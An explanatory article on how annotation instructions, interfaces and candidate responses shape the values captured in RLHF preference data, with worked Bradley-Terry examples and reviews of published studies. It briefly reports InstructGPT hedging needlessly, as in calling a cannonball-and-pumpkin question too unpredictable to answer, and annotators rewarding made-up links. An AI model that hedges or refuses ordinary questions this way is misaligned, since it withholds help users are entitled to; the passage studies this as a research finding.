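# How annotation interface and task design shape the values recorded in preference data

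## How a human judgment becomes training data

Preference data record which of a language model's outputs people judged better, or how they rated each one. Developers of chat assistants use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to predict human judgments, scores highly. The people who give the judgments, called annotators, include paid contractors and ordinary users who answer a question that pops up in a product. They answer through an annotation instrument, which is everything that elicits the judgment: the instructions, the question, the items shown, the answer options and the screen.

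RLHF is older than chatbots. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to control problems, where people compared the behaviour of software agents whose goals were hard to write as a formula. In 2019 researchers applied it to language models by having people pick the best of four outputs. Later projects mostly had people compare pairs, first for summaries and then for general question answering and chat.

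Annotators' judgments reflect moral values as well as taste. Whether an assistant answers a question about a dying parent gently, bluntly or not at all depends partly on which kind of answer annotators preferred. It is hard to tell from the finished data how much of that preference comes from their convictions and how much from the interface and task design, and few people have tried to find out. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science and notes how little research there is on the effect of small changes to the interface.

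### From a click to a trained model

In a hypothetical example, a developer's prompts include a message from someone asking what to say to their father, who has early dementia and still drives. The language model produces two candidate responses (the outputs that an annotator sees for one prompt). Response A advises telling him plainly that he must stop, and taking the keys if he refuses. Response B suggests asking him how driving has felt lately and booking a driving assessment together. An annotator reads both and clicks A.

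The software then stores the prompt, with A in a field labelled "chosen" and B in a field labelled "rejected", and that can be the whole record. For this kind of training, the machine-learning library PyTorch documents a dataset class that requires only those two fields. "Chosen" is a relative term. As Lambert points out, both responses to a prompt may be wrong, and one of them is still recorded as chosen.

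Next the developer trains a reward model on many thousands of such records. A reward model is usually a language model with an altered final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. Nobody ever told it what score response A deserves. It has only the clicks, and the link between clicks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one output to the other:

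P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then the difference d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73. The model predicts that A would win about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, since the prediction depends only on the difference.

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the clicks. The standard loss, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to what the annotator actually did:

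loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of chosen − score of rejected

| Score difference, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The training algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss. Each pair's effect on the parameters is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice, so a pair that the scores already rank correctly by a wide margin has little effect, while a pair that they rank backwards has a large one.

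The difference between two responses' scores reflects how often people choose one over the other. A plain choice between two responses does not measure how much the choice matters to them. If 100 people compare A and B and 73 click A, the best-fitting difference is about 1, whether those 73 people cared a great deal or hardly at all. The difference would also be the same if one undecided person saw the pair 100 times and clicked A 73 times. If all 100 people click A, even with only a very slight preference, the formula by itself pushes the difference up without limit, and it stays finite only because training is short and other, similar pairs influence the scores.

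In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each complete response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No human judges these new responses individually. The click about the father who drives now slightly influences what the assistant tells strangers about their own parents, or about teenagers and motorbikes. Developers can also repeat the process. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained their models roughly every week and gave each new version to the annotators. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, but it fits the same kind of curve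 to the same annotator choices.

### What annotators see

For early versions of the assistant Claude, Bai and colleagues used an annotation interface that looked like a chat window. Annotators wrote whatever they liked to the model, which gave two responses at each turn. They chose the more "helpful and honest" one, and the conversation continued from there. They marked their choice on a scale that Lambert describes as having eight steps, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. They could also add notes and rate the whole conversation. The developers gave little guidance about what "helpful" meant and let annotators follow their intuitions. Early in the project, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data.

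Annotators using a second, nearly identical version of the screen had the opposite task. They tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* of the two responses.

Product interfaces are sparser. Lambert was using a version of ChatGPT when it displayed two answers side by side with a prompt to pick the one he preferred. He reproduces the screen as an example of how noisy this kind of data can be, because the two answers were so close in content. A user in that position has a task to finish and has probably read no guidelines. Other products show one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it. Some companies use this feedback only to compare models, not to train them.

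### What the record leaves out

In the example of the father who drives, the annotator may have clicked A because an uncle with dementia once caused a crash, because A was shorter, because the guidelines favoured direct advice, or because the two responses seemed about equally good and the annotator had to pick one. The record is the same in all four cases.

Some of this information is lost after collection. Bai and colleagues had a preference strength for every comparison, but they discarded the weakest comparisons and treated the rest as equal. Reducing judgments to chosen and rejected in this way is called binarisation. Other teams keep more of the information. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from Nvidia, three to five people independently judged each sample and marked how strong their preference was.

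Preference datasets less often record annotators' reasons. Annotators for an earlier Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), wrote justifications for their choices, and about 90% of these mentioned matters of substance such as correctness or clarity. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned flattery or agreement with the user, although earlier research had found that both sway people's judgments. The paper attributes this to its guidance, which told annotators to concentrate on substance. That may be right, but the figures could be the same if the guidance had mainly taught annotators which reasons to write down.

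Omitting the annotators' instructions from the record can do more damage than any other omission, because the instructions determine what a click means. In one of Anthropic's two datasets, annotators clicked to mark the better response, and in the other they clicked to mark the worse one. Instructions can also differ in less obvious ways. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told its annotators to go by their own opinion, and notes that "preference" data often come from people applying an external rubric. One record may therefore reflect what an annotator thinks, while an identical record reflects what an annotator took a company's policy to be.

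Developers often publish almost nothing about their annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documentation, found that Google's reports on its early Gemini models include a general statement about considering diversity in "certain" data projects, but don't indicate whether those projects included preference data. The survey found no account of how Google screened or trained the annotators, and no figure for how much preference data they produced.

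### Preferences and values

A preference here is a judgment that one output is better than another. A value is something a person takes to matter, such as safety, honesty or a father's independence. The click on A is evidence of a preference, but inferring a value from it takes further assumptions, because many values could explain the same click and people who share a value may still choose differently. An annotator who cares deeply about the father's independence could still choose A if they judge that this particular father is already a danger to other people. Values like this one, whose meaning and weight depend on the person and the situation, are situated values, and a bare comparison gives annotators very little room to express them.

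Bai and colleagues told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers. The annotators still often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, probably because they did not check the links rather than because they valued made-up ones. The developers had not expected them to do much checking anyway. The reward model receives the preferred text, including the links, but no information about whether anyone checked them.

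In reinforcement learning, "value" is a technical term for an estimate of future reward, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick complain that writing about RLHF confuses this sense with the moral one. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that RLHF meets essentially none of the conditions of a theorem from economics that might otherwise justify turning preferences into numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In RLHF, Lambert argues, preferences drift while people label, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions.

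Lambert, Gilbert and Zick listed six "presumptions", by which they meant premises that practitioners relied on without stating them. The list is now a historical document, since it describes RLHF as of 2023, but it is still a good inventory of what has to be true if clicks are to stand for values:

1. Finite data are enough to reach an optimal solution in a complex environment. The idea comes from control theory and games, where success has a definite measure. A conversation about dementia has none.
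2. People's preferences shift with time and context, and a fixed reward function remains a good target all the same.
3. "Pairwise preferences can suitably perform as a basis of human values."
4. One model can represent many people by aggregating and comparing what each of them wants. Economists have disputed for decades whether anyone can do this.
5. The only preferences in the model are those in the data that the developer collected. Yet a reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, with whatever biases it absorbed from its earlier training text.
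6. The process extracts preferences evenly, so that a choice about health care and a choice about food come through equally well.

The practice has a reasonable defence. Bai and colleagues tested whether their scores predicted choices at the rate that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. The match was very close for helpfulness, though the model was slightly under-confident when harmlessness data was mixed in. That is enough for a developer who only wants an assistant that people like to use, and it doesn't require the third presumption. But the test compares predicted clicks with actual clicks from the same group of annotators on the same kind of screen. If the screen or the instructions biased everyone towards a certain sort of answer, the reward model would reproduce that bias and still pass. The presumptions start to matter when someone claims that the finished model reflects human values,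 or treats a preference dataset as a survey of them.

### How much of the labelling is still human

By 2026 a second language model often supplies the label in place of a person, so a model's preferences can no longer be presumed to come entirely from the collected human data. Nobody outside the large companies can say how often this happens. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that training now goes well beyond human feedback, often using synthetic data generated from a written statement of how the model should behave, but that human feedback still plays "a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and are not very open about how they do it. This evidence suggests that AI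 feedback has replaced a large but unknown share of human labelling without making it obsolete.

Synthetic data is attractive because it is cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at between one and two cents, and compares three small open models trained on whatever each budget would buy. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. On general helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at a budget of $13,000. On summarisation, human data never caught up. These results call for some caution because the synthetic examples had machine-written prompts and responses as well as machine-made labels, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the labeller. The finished models were also judged by a language model,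 which may share some preferences with the one that did the labelling. In a check on 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judge agreed with two of the paper's authors 72% and 76% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time.

An AI judge also has an interface, which includes a prompt telling it what to look for and the order in which it sees the responses. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) lists known biases of such judges towards longer answers, models similar to themselves and whichever answer comes first. To counter the order bias, Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling model judge every pair 32 times in shuffled order and took the majority vote.

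## The instructions annotators are given

In the example of the father with dementia who still drives, an annotator could call either response more helpful. Response B (ask him how driving has felt, book an assessment together) gives the user something to say, which is what they asked for. Response A (tell him he must stop, take the keys if he refuses) gets the father off the road sooner. The word "helpful" isn't enough to choose between them, so the annotator needs a further rule, and has to make one up if the developer's guidelines don't contain one.

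### Two sets of guidelines from 2022

OpenAI published long excerpts from its guidelines for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which employed about 40 contractors as "labelers". OpenAI asked them to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term with examples. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful output rejects the premise rather than calling the matter unclear. A harmless output gives no bad real-world advice.

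When these criteria conflicted, labellers in most cases had to rank the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. They could reverse this only if one output was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labellers ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

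That order of priorities applied only to the final evaluations. When labellers were producing the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that doing otherwise would have meant difficult design decisions, which they left for later, and that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". In the father's case, a labeller following the training rule might well pick B, because it answers the question. Under the evaluation rule, the same labeller, with the same convictions, might pick A, because the topic is medical and B leaves a possibly dangerous driver on the road until the assessment.

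The guidelines also changed during the project. At first, labellers judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". Because this required too much speculation about how people would use the output, OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", though they did not test this by removing the instruction. For example, the model's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell what would happen. The researchers also acknowledge that they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the guidelines and answered labellers' questions about edge cases. They call for more study of how different instructions affect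 the data.

In the same year, Anthropic instead left annotators to their own intuitions. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They chose annotators for their writing quality, without screening for agreement, and later found that annotators and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. OpenAI had screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%.

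Anthropic's annotators still had some guidance. A pop-up window gave basic instructions, and staff discussed hard cases with the regular annotators on Slack. The annotators did not need a rule for trading helpfulness against harmlessness, since they judged only one of the two at a time. The developers made that trade-off when they decided how to mix the two datasets.

Both sets of guidelines are now out of date. By the end of 2022, Anthropic was already using a different method. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), humans judged helpfulness, while a language model judged harmlessness by applying written principles. These principles serve the same purpose as guidelines for human annotators.

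### Applying a rule or giving a view

OpenAI mostly wanted labellers to apply its rules, and Anthropic mostly wanted annotators' own judgment. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Prescriptive guidelines set out one belief for annotators to apply, whether or not they share it. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own beliefs, much as an opinion survey does.

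To compare descriptive and prescriptive instructions, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group was given the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech, but no further guidelines.

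| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The high agreement in the second group shows that 20 people could apply the same rule, not that they came to share a view of hate speech. The control group's result is more worrying for preference data. Its members had a definition and a question that sounded like a rule, but they agreed no more than people who were simply giving their opinions, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. A developer that defines "harmless" in a sentence or two may therefore believe annotators are applying its policy when they are mostly giving their opinions. This was a small experiment on hate speech with a yes-or-no answer, so the size of the effect could be quite different for comparisons of chatbot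 responses.

Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general. A company that wants a model to follow its content policy needs prescriptive data, in which disagreement points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. A researcher who wants to know what people believe needs descriptive data, in which disagreement may itself be a finding. They object to collecting data without choosing between the two, because the resulting data neither represent a range of beliefs nor consistently apply one.

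Even detailed guidelines don't settle every case. OpenAI ended its advice on trade-offs by telling labellers to use their best judgment. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. Annotators need it whenever principles conflict or fail to decide a case. They devised metrics for when and how people and models use discretion, and applied them to datasets of safety judgments. They warn that annotators may use discretion arbitrarily, and that a model may fail to learn how annotators used it. They found that models trained on these datasets developed their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles, which in their view calls into question the purpose of having principles at all.

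It is hard to check how annotators used their discretion because they don't usually record which guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the guidelines that apply to each item alongside its label. It found only one earlier project, on detecting antisemitism, that had required annotators to do this. In the father's case, such a record would show whether an annotator clicked A because of a rule about medical risk or a rule about clear language.

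### Three roles for annotators

Whether annotators should apply a rule or give their own view depends on why their judgments should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

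| Role | Wording that fits it | Suitable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People who judge as the designers would |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative group, or good judges of the community's views |
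| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative sample of the public |

The roles differ most when designers and annotators disagree. Under the extension role, designers can overrule an annotator freely, since the annotator was only trying to anticipate their view. Under the evidence role, designers would be irrational to ignore a judgment that gives them new information. Under the authority role, they have a reason to comply even if they are still convinced that the annotators are wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority, which requires a representative group and designers who have agreed to be bound by it.

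A developer can't coherently select annotators for agreeing with its staff and also present them as representatives of the public. But evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury. People obey a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because of how jurors are chosen.

Coyne classes the InstructGPT project as extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, and finds inconsistencies in both. Anthropic, for example, said it did not want "to define or prescribe" what its key terms meant, but then advised annotators on hard cases over Slack. He objects that InstructGPT's instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves annotators unsure whether to use the company's standard, their community's or their own.

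Coyne's complaint is a little unfair, because the sentence he quotes introduced pages of definitions and examples. All 19 labellers who answered a survey by OpenAI agreed that the instructions had made clear what they were supposed to do. But people can find instructions clear and still read them differently, and Coyne is right that the guidelines mixed two standards. They were mostly company rules, but labellers were told to break ties by choosing the output they themselves would rather receive.

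Coyne proposes splitting the task up and choosing a role for each part. Designers can decide the assistant's tone. Knowledgeable people should judge whether advice about a drug dose is correct. He thinks democratic input is needed on whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Applied to the father who drives, this approach would separate the factual question of how dangerous his driving is from the question of how much risk his independence is worth, on which reasonable people disagree. A single comparison of A and B combines the two questions. If they are split, someone must decide how much each part counts, and Coyne accepts that this decision again raises the question of whose judgment should prevail. His argument is conceptual, and he calls for experiments on how much instructions affect what annotators do.

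### An experiment in steering choices

One such experiment comes from a neighbouring field, in which people compare sequences of actions by a software agent. Every training algorithm assumes some account of how people choose, and researchers usually adjust that account to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes they do.

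They studied two main accounts. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the clip in which the agent earns more points. Under the regret model, people prefer the clip in which the agent's decisions cost it less, compared with the best it could have done. When nothing in the game depends on chance, the two quantities are:

partial return = points earned during the clip

regret = best total possible from the start − (points earned during the clip + best total still possible from its end)

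The paper illustrates the difference with a van that loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination (the distances here are invented), so the best possible total is 45. In one clip it drives three moves the wrong way and collects a coin on the third, while in the other it drives three moves towards its destination.

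| | Wrong way, with a coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned during the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best total still possible from its end | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final total | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The partial-return model scores the wrong turn one point higher, while the regret model scores the sensible route five points higher. Both models turn these differences into probabilities with the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model so, taken at face value, the first predicts that people will choose the wrong turn 73% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will therefore misinterpret a sensible choice.

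In the experiments, participants first learned the rules and points of a similar delivery game, which also had roadblocks, costly brick roads and a sheep that ended the game with a loss of 50. They then compared pairs of short clips, mostly three moves long. The researchers tried three ways of steering them:

- **Displayed quantities.** The screen showed each clip's points or its regret, under the label "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use the numbers. This was a proof of concept, since a real developer doesn't know the points in advance.
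- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the quantity, practised choosing by it and received corrections. The final question also named it, for example by asking which path had "the highest score so far".
- **A reworded question.** In place of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

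The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the intended model, among participants who were steered and among a control group.

| Intervention | Intended model | Participants, steered and control | Control | Steered | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantities | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Displayed quantities | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
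| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

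Showing people a number or training them in a rule worked well. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. The paper's summary lists a slight trend in the intended direction for the regret question, but the percentages moved slightly the other way. Training in regret also failed to carry over to a new game with a spaceship. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. However, the control group was already choosing largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

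A last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A good decision could now turn out badly by chance, so the researchers added a third model, change in expected return, which also counts where the van happens to end up. The question they wrote for this model, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did not significantly shift choices towards it, but did significantly shift them towards the regret model. This may be the paper's most useful result for people who write annotation guidelines, because it shows that a small change of wording can shift choices in a direction the writer didn't expect.

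The researchers also trained reward functions on the data and checked how well an agent guided by them played. Steered data usually led to better play than control data. The clearest exception was data from annotators trained in partial return, which led to worse play. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of clips in which one van finishes early. When they added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, results improved for all the datasets.

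The samples are small. The tests on the reworded question treat more than 400 choices per group as separate observations, although nine people made them. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people recruited for that experiment, mostly because they had not understood the game well enough. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

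This work does not directly concern chatbot answers. Most preference data for language models compare single responses, for which the different models of how people choose largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter more as language models take on longer, multi-step tasks.

### Whose values steering records

One objection is that if a developer chooses a rule, trains people to follow it and then collects their choices, the data seem to record the developer's values rather than the annotators'. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves, which they call the underlying reward function.

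Their experiments can't really test that reply, because the researchers supplied the reward function themselves. Participants learned that a coin was worth 1 point and a sheep minus 50, and had no prior convictions about either. The experiments do show that people will follow a rule they only partly accept. Participants rated how often they agreed with their assigned rule on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for those trained in partial return and 6.3 for those trained in regret, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time.

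The researchers' control groups give them a better argument. When the question was simply "Which path do you prefer?", about 70% of choices fitted the regret model and about 55% fitted partial return, the model most algorithms assume. A developer who leaves the question alone and uses a standard algorithm therefore also misreads people. But changing the algorithm is another way to close that gap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that no model of choice will fit people exactly and that a less accurate one may be easier to train with. Those are good engineering reasons to change the question instead, but they are weaker if the aim is to find out what people value.

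The reply works when everyone already agrees on the goal and only needs to report on it consistently, but it doesn't apply to the case of the father who drives. Asking which response has "better immediate outcomes" favours taking his keys today, while asking which reflects "better decision-making" leaves more room for his trust and independence. Annotators disagree partly about how to weigh the present against the future, so an instruction that settles this decides part of the value question for them.

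Telling annotators what their answers are for may also change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two studies by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, from 2024 and 2025, as evidence that people often adjust their answers when they believe these will shape a learning system. Sometimes they override their own judgment to teach the system norms they want it to have. An annotator who would welcome blunt advice might reject it on behalf of strangers. This distorts the data for a developer who wants to predict what users will like, but it is close to what a developer who takes Coyne's authority role seriously is looking for. Coyne's sample wording for that role deliberately reminds annotators that they are deciding what the system may do.

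### Survey, rulebook and disclosure

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is both survey research and content moderation, the work of deciding what a platform allows. It is survey research because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgments, and content moderation because it determines which outputs a model will produce and which it will suppress.

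They find that, as a survey, it falls short of established standards, including construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure) and a clear definition of the population that respondents represent. As content moderation, it embeds its rules in a trained model, where outsiders can hardly examine them. The two practices also conflict, since survey researchers try not to influence the answers, while moderation teams tell their staff in advance what the right answers are. Developers who tell annotators how to interpret "good" behaviour and then describe the results as human preferences are moderating content but reporting it as a survey.

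Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in prescriptive guidelines because people can read the belief they contain and dispute it, but this is possible only if the guidelines are published. Facebook's 300-page rules for its moderators reached outsiders through a whistleblower in 2021. D'Alonzo and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's technical reports, product documentation and system cards (the documents that accompany new models) from 2017 onwards. They concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too thin for outsiders to assess properly which values the deployed systems favour. Their review covers only one company, so it doesn't rule out that other developers publish their current guidelines.

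Keeping the instructions secret also makes it easier to shift blame. Coyne warns of developers who attribute a model's behaviour to independent annotators while closely controlling what those annotators may decide. The annotators then appear partly responsible for harmful outputs, and outsiders who can't see the instructions can't tell that the annotators were following them.

Publishing only part of the instructions can also mislead readers. The long excerpt that OpenAI printed from its InstructGPT guidelines came from the final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness took priority over helpfulness. Helpfulness came first when annotators labeled the training data, so a reader who applied the excerpt to that data would misunderstand what it recorded.

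## The prompts and responses put up for comparison

Whatever their instructions, annotators can judge only what they are shown. For example, an annotator who believes that grown children should defer to their parents can't express that belief by choosing between two responses that recommend the same degree of deference.

### Why a shared feature leaves no trace

Suppose an annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of two features:

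score = (weight on directness × directness) + (weight on tradition × deference to tradition)

This example adds a third response, C, to the two about the father who drives. C suggests asking the father's older brother to raise the matter and letting the father decide. The feature values are invented.

| Response | Directness | Deference to tradition |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell him to stop, take the keys if he refuses | 3 | 1 |
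| B: ask how driving has felt, book an assessment | 1 | 1 |
| C: ask his older brother to raise it, let him decide | 1 | 3 |

The difference in score between A and B is 2 × the weight on directness plus 0 × the weight on tradition. If the weight on directness is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, whether the weight on tradition is 0, 5 or −5. Collecting more comparisons of this pair therefore would not help estimate the weight on tradition.

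Comparing A with C also involves tradition, but the difference is now 2 × (weight on directness − weight on tradition), so we can infer from the clicks only how far one weight exceeds the other. An annotator who cares about neither feature and one who cares strongly and equally about both would each pick A half the time. Adding a comparison of B with C solves this, because directness cancels out and only the weight on tradition remains.

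*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proves that the weights can be learned only if the differences between the compared items together span all the features, however many there are. With two features, this requires at least two pairs whose differences aren't multiples of each other. If the condition fails, more data of the same kind doesn't help.

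A real reward model has no separate feature for tradition, and it can learn about tradition from other prompts. But if responses throughout a dataset agree on tradition, annotators' choices provide no information about how they value it, and the reward model keeps whatever biases it started with.

### How much the usual candidates differ

Developers commonly get candidate responses by running one model several times, with some randomness in word choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, tested whether this produces enough variety in values.

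To begin the study, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to their mother, and picked one of four short responses. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The other three came from a set of four answers that the same model wrote to reflect different perspectives on a value dimension. The researchers chose these three by hand, taking two from opposite ends of the dimension and one in between.

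Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, diversity, a say in decisions). A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. People's average scores varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries.

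Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' averages leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had scores at or above the models' lowest on both dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

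Noise probably exaggerates the spread among people. Each participant saw about seven sets per dimension, and the main analysis dropped every set in which they picked the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. A typical American was therefore left with roughly three choices per dimension, and someone picking at random among the three remaining options would miss the exact middle about three times in four. The models' scores are averaged over all the prompts, so they contain far less of this noise. But noise can't explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way.

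Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" whose answers to open-ended prompts converge. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed that study and found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed its similarity threshold simply because they answered the same prompt. Some convergence remained after allowing for this, but without human answers to compare, there was no way to tell how unusual it was. The Meta study does include data from people, and it measures values rather than similar wording. Its comparison is still uneven, because people chose from a deliberately varied set of responses while the models wrote open-ended answers.

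Annotators usually see at most four candidates, so the most relevant figures for preference data are those for sets of four. When the researchers drew four answers from one model in the usual way, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varies the words more than the values. Asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and asked some version of what was on the user's mind.

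### Asking for different answers

To get more varied answers, the researchers had one model write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For the procrastinator, GPT-4o now defended taking a break in one answer and suggested five minutes of work in another. Average coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied.

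To see whether this helps training, the Meta researchers took opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 models that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They paired the prompts with three kinds of candidates: independent answers from Llama, PRISM's original answers from the 21 models, and answers that Llama wrote together under the new instruction. GPT-4o marked whichever answer best expressed a given value. The researchers then adapted two Llama models to each dataset by four methods, and GPT-4o compared the results with the original models. A win rate of 50% means no shift towards the value. These are the results for the larger model after direct preference optimization:

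| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

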